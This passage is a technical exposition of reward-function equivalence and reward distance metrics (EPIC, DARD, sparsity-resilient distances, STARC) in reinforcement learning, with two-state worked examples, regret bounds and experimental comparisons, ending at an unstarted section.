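The theorem treats some reward functions as equivalent even though they rank lotteries over whole trajectories differently. Under (0, 0, 0, 1), starting in state 2 and staying there returns 2, and starting in state 1 and moving to 2 returns 1. Under (0, 1, −2, 0) the returns are 0 and 1, so the preference reverses. The ranking of policies does not change, because a policy controls only what happens after the start. Skalse and colleagues find in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* that shaping preserves preferences over lotteries of trajectories exactly when the potential has the same value at every starting state. Together with positive scaling,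 such shaping corresponds to the positive affine transformations of the return. S'-redistribution can also change these preferences, except on transitions that the agent can never make, because a lottery over trajectories can change the odds of success and failure.

### Counting dimensions

Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. A reward function on transitions has |S||A||S| entries. S'-redistribution leaves only the expected reward for each state and action, which is |S||A| numbers. Shaping removes one more dimension for each state. It removes no fewer, because with γ below 1 no potential except zero leaves all the expected rewards unchanged. What remains has

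|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

dimensions. For 32 states and 4 actions, the count falls from 4096 to 128 and then to 96. Positive scaling removes one more, so apart from total indifference the classes form a sphere of dimension 95. Centering and scaling utilities over 4096 outcomes would leave a sphere of dimension 4094.

Defining rewards only on states and actions leads to the same 96 dimensions. S'-redistribution alone then cannot change the reward, and shaping alone usually makes it depend on the next state. Together, they can still change the reward by adding γ times the expected value of Φ(s') and subtracting Φ(s). There is again one such change for each potential, so the simpler definition removes the redundancy between chance outcomes but not the redundancy across time.

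### Three senses of "the same goal"

The policy-ordering theorem uses only one standard for when two reward functions express the same goal. A stricter or looser standard gives a different quotient space.

Under the loosest of the usual standards, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in one environment. We can then choose a new value for every state and adjust the rewards freely, as long as the originally optimal actions achieve those values exactly and every other action falls short by any amount. Each class is determined by which actions are optimal in each state, so the quotient is finite. Skalse and Abate count (2^|A| − 1)^|S| classes, which is 9 for the two-state world and about 4 × 10³⁷ for 32 states and 4 actions.

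Gleave and colleagues explain how this standard can fail. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but a program learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the program goes to A and appears to have learned the right preferences. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Learning algorithms also often fail to find the best policy in practice, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* points out, so the order of the other policies matters too.

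Requiring two reward functions to order all policies alike in one environment is a stricter standard and gives the sphere of dimension 95. Whether they are equivalent still depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the reward function (0, 0, 0, 1) gives a return of 0 both for always switching and for going to state 1 and staying there. Under (0, 1, −2, 0), always switching has an expected return of −5, and staying in state 1 has −1. The two reward functions are therefore equivalent at γ = 0.5 but not at γ = 0.9. Skalse and Abate prove that, whenever actions affect what happens next, shaping with the wrong discount factor can change even the optimal policies. They find this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

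A third standard requires equivalent reward functions to have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor, whatever the transition probabilities and starting states. Gleave and colleagues meet this standard by counting two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, not by S'-redistribution. For 32 states and 4 actions, removing shaping leaves 4096 − 32 = 4064 dimensions, and normalizing scale then gives a sphere of dimension 4063.

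Shaping and scaling are enough for agreement in every environment, but they are not always necessary. Skalse and Abate give a counterexample with two states and two reward functions, both of which are zero except when the agent takes one particular action in state 1. For that action, the first function gives a reward of 1 if the agent stays in state 1 and 0.5 if it moves to state 2, and the second gives 0.5 and 1. The action's expected reward in state 1 is positive under both functions, whatever the transition probabilities, so both always rank policies by how often, with discounting, the agent takes it there. Yet no combination of shaping and scaling turns one function into the other. This does not contradict Ng, Harada and Russell, because their result concerns a term that is safe to add to every reward function, and the difference between these two is safe to add only to some.

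Which standard of equivalence to use depends on the claim. Predicting what a perfect optimizer will do in a known environment requires only the optimal policies, while comparing imperfect policies there requires the whole order over policies. If the environment may change, agreement in a single environment is not enough. Depending on the standard, a statement about "most goals" can concern a finite set, a 95-dimensional sphere or a 4063-dimensional sphere, all built from the same table of rewards.

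### The circle in the two-state world

In full, a reward function for the two-state world has eight entries, for two states, two actions and two next states. Four of them concern impossible transitions, such as choosing to stay and ending up in the other state. The other four are r₁₁, r₁₂, r₂₁ and r₂₂, and shaping removes two dimensions, one for each state. We can choose the potential so that the reward for staying becomes 0 in both states, by setting Φ to 2r₁₁ in state 1 and 2r₂₂ in state 2. The result is (0, p, q, 0), with

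p = r₁₂ + r₂₂ − 2r₁₁ and q = r₂₁ + r₁₁ − 2r₂₂.

The number p is the gain from moving from state 1 to state 2 and staying there, compared with staying in state 1. The number q is the corresponding gain for moving from state 2 to state 1. Two reward functions differ by shaping exactly when they have the same p and q, so the shaping classes form a plane. If positive rescalings also count as equivalent, only the direction of (p, q) matters, so the classes form a circle plus a single point for total indifference, where p = q = 0.

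Four arcs of this circle have a single optimal policy each:

- Always staying put is best if p and q are both negative.
- Going to state 2 and remaining there is best if p is positive and q is below −p/2.
- Going to state 1 and remaining there is best if q is positive and p is below −q/2.
- Always switching is best if p is above −q/2 and q is above −p/2.

The halves appear because an agent that leaves one state can return on the next step and collect the reward for doing so, discounted by a factor of 0.5. The arcs meet at four points, where the agent has two equally good actions in one of the states. The four arcs, the four points and total indifference make up the nine classes in Skalse and Abate's count. Giving all nine equal weight would make ties look common, although they occupy only four points on the circle.

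Reward functions in the same arc can still rank policies differently. Staying put is best under both (0, −1, −2, 0) and (0, −2, −1, 0), but the first ranks going to state 2 above going to state 1, and the second reverses that order. If the reward depends only on the move, two reward functions that order policies alike in this world can differ only by shaping and scaling, so they also order policies alike in every other environment.

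Setting the reward for staying to zero is only one way to pick a representative. Jenner and colleagues pick the shortest reward function in each shaping class, which is the one perpendicular to every possible shaping term. With equal weight on all four moves, this rule replaces (0, 1, 0, 0) with (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1), which expresses the same goal. "Shortest" and "perpendicular" depend on an inner product, which they define with a weight for each transition. They concede that equal weights are "arguably somewhat canonical" when there are finitely many states and actions. If states and actions are continuous, even a uniform weighting depends on the coordinates used to describe them.

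## EPIC: comparing reward functions after removing shaping and scale

Even if we know which reward functions express the same goal, we still need a way to measure how far apart two different goals are. Researchers usually judge a learned reward function by training a policy on it and scoring that policy under the true reward. Training is slow, and a bad score may be due to the training rather than the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that doesn't require training a policy, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC first replaces each reward function with a canonical representative shared by all its shaped versions. It then measures how strongly the two representatives correlate, which removes scale.

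### Removing the shaping

The canonical representative of R, which they call the canonically shaped reward, is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

E denotes expected value. S and S' are independent random states with the same distribution, and A is a random action. The person computing the distance chooses the state and action distributions, and the calculation doesn't use the environment's transition probabilities.

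The formula is easier to read if we write m(s) for the average reward for leaving state s by a random action to a random next state, and M for the average of m over all states. Then

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

Suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ whose average is F. The reward changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and m(s) changes by γF − Φ(s). The three corrections then cancel the shaping piece by piece:

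- The term −m(s) changes by Φ(s) − γF, which cancels the −Φ(s) in the shaped reward.
- The term γm(s') changes by γ²F − γΦ(s'), which cancels the γΦ(s').
- The term −γM changes by γF − γ²F, which cancels the constants left over from the other two.

The corrections shape R using m as the potential and shift it by a constant, so C(R) expresses the same goal as R.

In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, the reward function (0, 1, 0, 0) gives 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 0 otherwise. With uniform distributions, m is 0.5 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and M is 0.25.

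| Move | Reward | γm(s') | −m(s) | −γM | Canonical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

If we first shape the rewards with Φ = 0 in state 1 and Φ = 2 in state 2, they become (0, 2, −2, −1). Then m is 1 in state 1 and −1.5 in state 2, and M is −0.25. The canonical reward for staying in state 1 is 0 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.125 = −0.375, as before, and the canonical rewards for the other three moves are also unchanged.

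### From correlation to a sphere

The second step compares the two canonical rewards on random transitions from a coverage distribution, which decides how much each transition counts. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards under this distribution, the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly opposed ones.

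The EPIC distance D is half the straight-line distance between two points on a sphere of radius 1. The points are X and Y, the two canonical rewards after subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Length is measured by root mean square under the coverage distribution. X and Y both have mean square 1, so they lie on the sphere. The mean of their product is ρ, so the mean of (X − Y)² is 1 − 2ρ + 1 = 2 − 2ρ, which equals 4D². The straight line between them therefore has length 2D. If θ is the angle between them, then ρ = cos θ and D = sin(θ/2).

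Because D is half an ordinary distance, it obeys the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property when the true reward is hard to look up. One can build a stand-in that is easier to look up, check once that it lies within 0.05 of the true reward, and compare all later candidates with the stand-in. Each resulting distance is then off by at most 0.05. EPIC is a pseudometric rather than a metric because equivalent reward functions have distance zero even if their numbers differ.

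The reward function (0, 0, 0, 1), which rewards staying in state 2, is at a nonzero distance from (0, 1, 0, 0). Its canonical form is (−0.125, 0.125, −0.625, 0.625). With equal weight on all four moves, the correlation between the two canonical forms is −0.12 and the distance is 0.75.

The coverage distribution can change this distance a great deal. If we leave the canonical rewards as they are and give 80% of the weight to moves out of state 1, the distance falls to 0.63. If moves out of state 2 get 80% instead, it rises to 0.86. With all the weight on moves out of state 1, the distance is 0, because in that state both functions reward moving more than staying. Yet the best policy under the first function is to switch back and forth forever, while under the second it is to go to state 2 and stay there. The coverage distribution supplies the weights of the inner product, so it sets the angles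 between goals.

### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the return an agent loses by following the wrong policy. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B when the true reward is R_A, its regret is at most

16 · K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖ is the size of the true reward function and D is the EPIC distance. The factor K measures how well the coverage distribution covers the two optimal policies. K times the coverage probability of each transition must be at least the probability that either policy makes that transition at any given time step. If the coverage distribution gives zero probability to a transition that one of the policies makes, no K is large enough and the theorem says nothing. With uniform coverage of all transitions, K need never exceed |S|²|A|, the number of transitions. Leaving out transitions that can't occur makes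 K smaller.

The bound is very loose. In the comparison above with equal weights, K is 4, because the second policy soon moves from state 2 to itself with certainty, while that move has a coverage probability of 1/4. The root-mean-square size of (0, 1, 0, 0) is 0.5, so the bound is 48. The actual regret, with equally likely starting states, is 0.5, and no policy's regret could exceed 1. The theorem is more useful for showing that regret goes to zero as the distance does, in every environment that the coverage distribution adequately covers.

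A large EPIC distance does not guarantee high regret. If the environment sends the agent to a random state regardless of its action, and the rewards depend only on the states, all policies earn the same expected return and regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

### Gridworlds, point masses and learned rewards

One test used a three-by-three grid. The reward functions Sparse and Dense look unrelated, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so their EPIC distance is 0. Two others, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves as intended. If it sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff is to take the top row, with a penalty of 1, to avoid falling into a cell with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27. Training a policy in the grid without slipping would have made the two look equivalent.

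Gleave and colleagues also compared EPIC with two simpler methods on an agent that accelerates left or right along a line. One method correlates the total returns of whole episodes. It gave a distance of 0.56 for a pair of equivalent rewards, because the starting position was random and shaping shifts the return by a different amount from each start. The other method searches one reward function's equivalence class for the member nearest to the other function. It gave 0.58 for an equivalent pair because of an error in the numerical search, and it took 31 hours for a set of comparisons that EPIC finished in under two. EPIC put the rewards in each equivalent pair within 0.001 of each other.

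The most informative experiment used a maze in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four reward functions from data generated with the true reward: one by regression on reward values, one from comparisons between trajectories, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. They measured each function's distance from the true reward under three kinds of coverage: a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the same maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them by the true reward, where returns closer to zero are better.

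| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
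| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The four learned rewards rank in the same order by distance under all three kinds of coverage, and the two with small distances trained much better policies. Four rewards that split into a good pair and a bad pair are weak evidence for a general rule, although distance and regret also rose and fell together across versions saved during training.

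### The Mirage reward

The last row of the table is Mirage, a reward function that Gleave and colleagues built to defeat the method. It agrees with the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A policy trained on Mirage performs about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. Under random coverage, Mirage's distance from the true reward is only 0.017, less than that of any learned reward, because a random policy rarely reaches that spot. Under expert coverage the distance is 0.00005, because the expert almost never goes there. Under mixed coverage it is 0.397, because the expert's steps often carry the point around the wall and the random steps lead it away from the goal.

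They also tried four odder coverage distributions, including one that pairs unrelated states and one that confines the agent to a small square away from the goal. Mirage's distance stayed at or below 0.042 in all four, so only one of the seven distributions gave it a large distance, even though it leads to terrible behaviour. Confining the agent to the square also made a good reward function look bad, raising the distance of the regression reward, one of the two good ones, to 0.705.

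They reply that any method that only samples a reward function's outputs, including training a policy, can miss a flaw it never samples. They recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. That is sensible advice, but the person computing the distance has to judge which transitions are plausible, and an error in that judgment can change the distance from 0.397 to nearly zero without any change to the two reward functions.

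### Attainable reward and chance outcomes

Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, have two main objections to EPIC. First, its regret bound is relative to the size of the reward function, but it should be relative to how much an agent could gain or lose, which is the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. Second, EPIC removes shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it can treat two reward functions as different even if they rank all policies the same way in the given environment.

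An example shows that these objections are closely connected. Suppose an attempt to move succeeds three times in four. Take two reward functions with small, exactly opposite rewards, and add to both a bonus of 1000 for success and a penalty of 3000 for failure. These additions average to zero, so they don't change any policy's expected return, and the two functions still rank all policies in opposite orders. But the additions dominate both canonical rewards, so with ordinary coverage the EPIC distance is close to zero. An agent that optimizes one function therefore does as badly as possible by the other, even though EPIC treats the two as nearly the same. The bound still holds because it scales with the size of the reward function, which is now in the thousands. Skalse and colleagues call a distance sound if it gives a bound relative to the attainable range, and they prove that EPIC is not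 sound, whatever the transition probabilities.

One defense of EPIC is that it was built for environments that may change. If the chance of success drops to one half, each attempt loses an average of 1000 under both reward functions, so attempts are disastrous under both, even though the two goals looked opposed before. The small EPIC distance was right for this new environment, and a distance tied to the old one would have been misleading. EPIC needs no knowledge of the dynamics, but as a result it can assign a small distance to reward functions that favor opposite behavior in a particular environment.

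Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. Skalse and Abate's counterexample, with its rewards of 1 and 0.5 swapped, is such a pair. With two actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.5, the EPIC distance between its two functions is 0.40, about the same as Mirage's distance from the truth under mixed coverage.

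### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's averages run over random pairs of states, including pairs that no action connects. For a reward function in the form of a neural network this is a practical problem. As Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out, a household robot's training data contains no example of teleporting across a room, so the network's reward for doing so is arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment:

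C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' is a possible next state after s, and S'' a possible next state after s'. Shaping still cancels, and the last step is again a Pearson distance.

They tested both distances on a task in which an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. One reward function matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returned random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did well, and DARD put it at distance 0 from the true reward, but EPIC with random coverage put it at 0.642. A good reward function learned by regression was at 0.028 under DARD and 0.690 under EPIC. On a task with a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It put the one learned from comparisons at 0.165, though its policy earned only 33, and the one learned by regression at 0.182, though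 its policy earned 82. DARD ranked them correctly by a small margin, at 0.064 and 0.050.

EPIC can still work with learned rewards. In *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel (2022) used it to choose among skills that a simulated robot arm had learned in advance, each with its own learned reward. They picked the skill whose reward had the smallest EPIC distance from the reward for a new task. They computed this distance on states drawn uniformly from the workspace, without trying out any skills. Before any further training, the chosen skill scored 80 on a pushing task and 96 on a reaching task, while the best scores from methods that tried skills out were 75 and 97. These scores are averages of three runs, and the method requires the new task's reward function to be known.

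DARD also has weaknesses. Wulfe and colleagues found that it responds to noise when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as happens when the reward is the distance to a goal and the time steps are short. Skalse and colleagues object that the last term of its formula depends on both s and s' in a way that no potential can reproduce, so the transformed reward may not express the same goal as the original, and applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once. That term can also involve impossible transitions. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two reward functions that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance even though every policy earns the same reward under both. The DARD paper also gave no regret bound.

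### When most transitions are missing

A dataset may not contain the transitions that either formula needs. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid. There are at least 10,000 transitions if any cell can lead to any cell, including itself, but an agent that moves one cell at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 of them. The rewards for the rest may be unknown or undefined.

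If we average only over transitions in the data, shaping may no longer cancel. In the two-state world, suppose the data lack the move from state 2 to state 1. The reward function (0, 1, 0, 0) then gives 0, 1 and 0 on the three remaining moves, and its shaped version gives 0, 2 and −1. The average over moves from state 1 still covers both next states, but the average over moves from state 2 covers only one, so the potentials don't fully cancel. Correlation would ignore the remainder if it were the same on every move, but it varies. With equal weights on the three moves, the EPIC distance between these two equivalent reward functions is therefore 0.17 instead of 0.

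Nyanhongo and colleagues propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, which adds extra averages to the canonicalization step to cope with uneven samples. They tested it in settings ranging from gridworlds to the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. In one application, they inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, then used the distances to find each reward function's nearest neighbours and identify which agent it came from. They report that their distance places rewards from the same agent closer together, and rewards from different agents further apart, than the earlier methods do.

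## STARC: distances that track worst-case regret

Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics, a family of distances, to address their objections to EPIC. A STARC metric applies to one environment, with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. A small distance guarantees that an agent optimizing one reward function loses little as measured by the other, and a large distance guarantees that it could lose a lot.

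### The parts of a STARC metric

Anyone who wants a STARC metric has to choose three things:

- A canonicalization c, which is a linear map on reward functions. R and c(R) may differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, and two reward functions get the same representative exactly when they differ only in those ways.
- A norm n, which measures the size of the canonical representative. Dividing by this size removes scale.
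- An admissible metric m, which measures the distance between the scaled representatives. A metric is admissible if it always lies between two positive constant multiples of the distance that some norm defines. The angle between two vectors qualifies, with a convention for the zero vector.

The distance is then

d(R₁, R₂) = m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where s(R) = c(R)/n(c(R)),

and s(R) is zero if c(R) is zero. By the policy-ordering theorem, d is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

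The easiest canonicalization to compute is value-adjusted levelling. It needs a reference policy π, which can be any policy, and V(s), the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The canonical reward is

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV(S') − V(s)],

where S' is a next state drawn from the environment's own transition probabilities. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution. Shaping R with a potential Φ lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so the changes in γV(S') and −V(s) cancel the shaping term. What remains is the gain from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

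In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, if π always stays put, levelling turns every reward function into the form (0, p, q, 0) used earlier. If π acts at random, (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125). EPIC with uniform distributions gives the same result here because a random action leads to a random state, but the two methods differ in most environments.

Another canonicalization, called minimal, extends Jenner and colleagues' rule of picking the shortest reward function to classes that also allow S'-redistribution. The changes that shaping and S'-redistribution can make form a linear subspace. Removing a reward function's component in this subspace leaves the shortest member of its class, because by Pythagoras' theorem every other member is longer. This orthogonal projection works for the Euclidean norm with any positive weights on the transitions. *Partial Identifiability and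 Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that several members of a class tie for shortest if the norm takes the largest absolute entry instead.

The norm n can also be the attainable range, which is the best policy's return minus the worst policy's. The range is a norm on the canonical representatives, though not on all reward functions. Some nonzero reward functions give every policy the same return and so have a range of zero, but canonicalization sends all of those to zero. Dividing by the range makes the difference between the best and worst returns the same for every goal. In the two-state world, the scaled representatives then form an octagon instead of a circle.

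### Soundness and completeness

The regret bound for EPIC compared only optimal policies, but Skalse and colleagues consider every change of policy. Suppose R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, so that an agent optimizing R₂ might move from π₁ to π₂. The loss under R₁ is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). Let W be the largest loss over all such pairs, as a share of R₁'s attainable range.

A distance is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all reward functions and all pairs of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

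J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all reward functions, at least one of these pairs of policies satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Completeness also requires the distance between two reward functions to be zero when each of them gives all policies equal return. When the range is positive, soundness and completeness together put W between L·d and U·d. Soundness rules out a small distance between goals that conflict badly, and completeness rules out a large distance between goals that hardly conflict.

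For example, let R₁ be (0, 1, 0, 0) and R₂ be (0, 0, 0, 1). Under R₁, always switching returns 1, the maximum, and staying put returns 0, the minimum. Under R₂, switching returns 0 and staying put returns 1. Changing from switching to staying put raises the return under R₂ but lowers it from the maximum to the minimum under R₁, so W is 1. The EPIC example, which compared only the two optimal policies, gave a loss of 0.5.

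### The polytope of occupancy measures

Every STARC metric is sound and complete. The reason is easiest to see geometrically, with policies as points and reward functions as directions.

A policy's return J(π) is the dot product of its occupancy measure with the rewards. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces such as a polygon or a cube, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the polytope's dimension as |S|(|A| − 1), which is also the number of dimensions left in the space of rewards after removing shaping and S'-redistribution. The dimensions match because those two changes are perpendicular to the polytope, so each shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

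In the two-state world, the polytope is a kite. Let x be the discounted frequency of moves from state 1 to state 2, and y the discounted frequency of moves from state 2 to state 1. These determine the other two frequencies. The policy of always staying put is at (0, 0), going to state 2 and staying there is at (0.5, 0), going to state 1 and staying there is at (0, 0.5), and always switching is at (1, 1). Up to a constant, each policy's return is px + qy.

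A reward function therefore assigns values to points in the polytope as a utility function assigns values to lotteries in the triangle. We can draw it as an arrow pointing where J rises fastest. If all transitions have equal weight, this arrow is the shortest representative.

To show soundness, suppose two scaled representatives differ by at most ε on any transition. Each policy's return then differs by at most ε/(1 − γ) between them. If π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under one, it can do worse under the other by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Undoing the scaling multiplies this loss by n(c(R₁)). Any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant multiples of each other, so n(c(R₁)) is at most a constant times the attainable range. This last step fails for EPIC because some of its nonzero canonical rewards have an attainable range of zero.

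The constant U can be large. If n is the attainable range and m is the largest difference on any transition, this argument gives U = 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 at γ = 0.95. No policy can lose more than the whole range, so the bound is uninformative at distances above 0.025.

To show completeness, let θ be the angle between the arrows of R₁ and R₂. The polytope contains a small ball. If θ is at most 90 degrees, we can choose a diameter of this ball along which J₁ changes as fast as possible while J₂ stays constant. The policies at its ends have the same value under R₂, but their values under R₁ differ by the length of R₁'s arrow times the diameter times sin θ. If θ is more than 90 degrees, moving directly opposite to R₁'s arrow raises J₂, so the loss under R₁ can be even larger. In both cases, a wide angle guarantees that some change of policy lowers J₁ without lowering J₂.

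The last step relates the angle θ to the STARC distance. The canonical representatives may be tilted relative to the polytope, but the projection that turns them into arrows is linear and invertible. Such a map can shrink angles only by a bounded factor, so a large STARC distance still implies a large θ. The constant L depends partly on the size of the ball, which is small if the agent rarely reaches some states.

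### What is unique about STARC

Suppose d and d' are both sound and complete, with constants L and U for d and L' and U' for d'. Then L·d ≤ W ≤ U'·d', so d is at most U'/L times d'. By the same argument, d' is at most U/L' times d. Two distances that bound each other by constant multiples are called bilipschitz equivalent. STARC metrics are sound and complete, so they are all bilipschitz equivalent to each other and to any other sound and complete distance.

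Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. Any two STARC metrics do agree on which reward functions are equivalent, and if a sequence of learned rewards approaches the truth under one, it does so under all. But they can disagree about which of two reward functions is closer to a third, even in the two-state world. The distances in this table are half the Euclidean distance after scaling to Euclidean length 1:

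| Canonicalization | (0, 1, 0, 0) becomes, before scaling | Distance to (0, 0, 0, 1) | Distance to (0, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling, π stays put | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Levelling, π acts at random | (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Shortest representative | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) | 0.78 | 0.41 |

With (0, 1, 0, 0) as the true reward, the worst-case regret W is 1 for (0, 0, 0, 1) and 0.75 for (0, 0, 1, 0). Levelling with the stay-put policy therefore ranks these two rewards in the wrong order, even though it satisfies both theorems, because the theorems' constants are loose enough to allow this.

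*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the last row's metric as its standard because it is convenient in proofs, and calls the choice "not very consequential" since all STARC metrics are bilipschitz equivalent. That is reasonable for theorems about whether a distance is zero. It is less reasonable when a particular number matters, or when someone wants to measure the share of goals in a region, because the factor by which one metric stretches distances relative to another can vary across the sphere.

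### The experiment with 223 distances

Skalse and colleagues list the choice of representative, norm and metric as an open practical question and ran a large experiment to compare the options. They generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, where each action could realistically lead to only a few next states. In each environment they drew pairs of random reward functions, some of which they made sparse, rescaled, shifted or shaped. Random pairs are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they also moved from one function to the other in 16 steps and compared the starting function with the function at each step. This gave 49,152 pairs from 192 environments, but the pairs are not independent because each group of 16 comes from the same two functions.

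The experiments covered 223 pseudometrics, made up of regret itself and 222 combinations of six ways of canonicalizing (including none) with various norms and metrics. The table shows how well some of them correlated with regret. L2 is the Euclidean norm, and L1 is the sum of the entries' absolute values.

| Canonicalization | L2 for norm and metric | L1 for norm and metric | Best combination tested |
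|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| Levelling without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| Value-adjusted levelling | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

Only value-adjusted levelling gives STARC metrics. It beat EPIC's canonicalization in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric, but a distance that is not a STARC metric scored highest, at 0.876. That distance does not remove S'-redistribution, and it weights transitions by their probability. The researchers suggest that this weighting may have a similar effect to removing S'-redistribution, because impossible transitions get zero weight.

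Eight of the ten best distances used value-adjusted levelling. Levelling gives the same reward for every next state, so weighting by transition probability only multiplies the levelled reward's L1 and L2 norms by a constant. The eight are therefore two distances, each counted four times, with correlations of 0.873 and 0.870.

Levelling's clearest advantage is that it depends less on the choice of norms. With scaling, its correlation never fell below 0.80 for any tested mix of L1 and L2 norms, weighted or unweighted, while EPIC's fell as low as 0.224 and DARD's as low as 0.178. Scaling mattered more than the choice of method or norm. Without it, even levelling's correlation reached only 0.14 to 0.17.

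The experiment does not directly test the theorems. It measured regret as the average loss from swapping the two optimal policies, whereas soundness and completeness concern the worst change between any two policies. It also left out the minimal canonicalization, which required too much computation.

### Noisy estimates in Reacher

A second test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. States and actions are continuous there, so the researchers estimated V with a neural network and the norms from random samples. They used L2 without halving it, which puts equivalent rewards at 0, perpendicular ones at about 1.41 and opposite ones at 2. These are the estimated distances from the true reward:

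| Reward function | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.26 |
| Random | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the one for the shaped reward should be 0. Its value of 0.90 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees between two functions that express the same goal. Skalse and colleagues say the estimates are too large, probably because the calculation sums absolute values and so makes all noise positive. That does not explain the last row, where the true distance is 2 and the estimate is too small. Independent errors in the two canonical rewards would explain both the overestimates and the underestimate, because they make any two vectors look closer to perpendicular. The estimates can still rank candidate rewards, but using them in a regret bound would be a mistake.

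Another practical objection comes from Nyanhongo and colleagues, who criticize STARC for relying on value functions, which take much more computation than the sample averages in EPIC and DARD. They also describe its improvement in correlation as marginal. Levelling requires evaluating a policy under each reward function, but not finding the best policy. Whether the improvement is marginal depends on the comparison. Levelling with L1 reaches a correlation of 0.873, compared with 0.778 for EPIC's original form and 0.861 for the best version of DARD. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the uniqueness claim without raising these objections, and recommends reward distances for offline evaluation when the true rewards are available.

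### Learning a reward from behaviour

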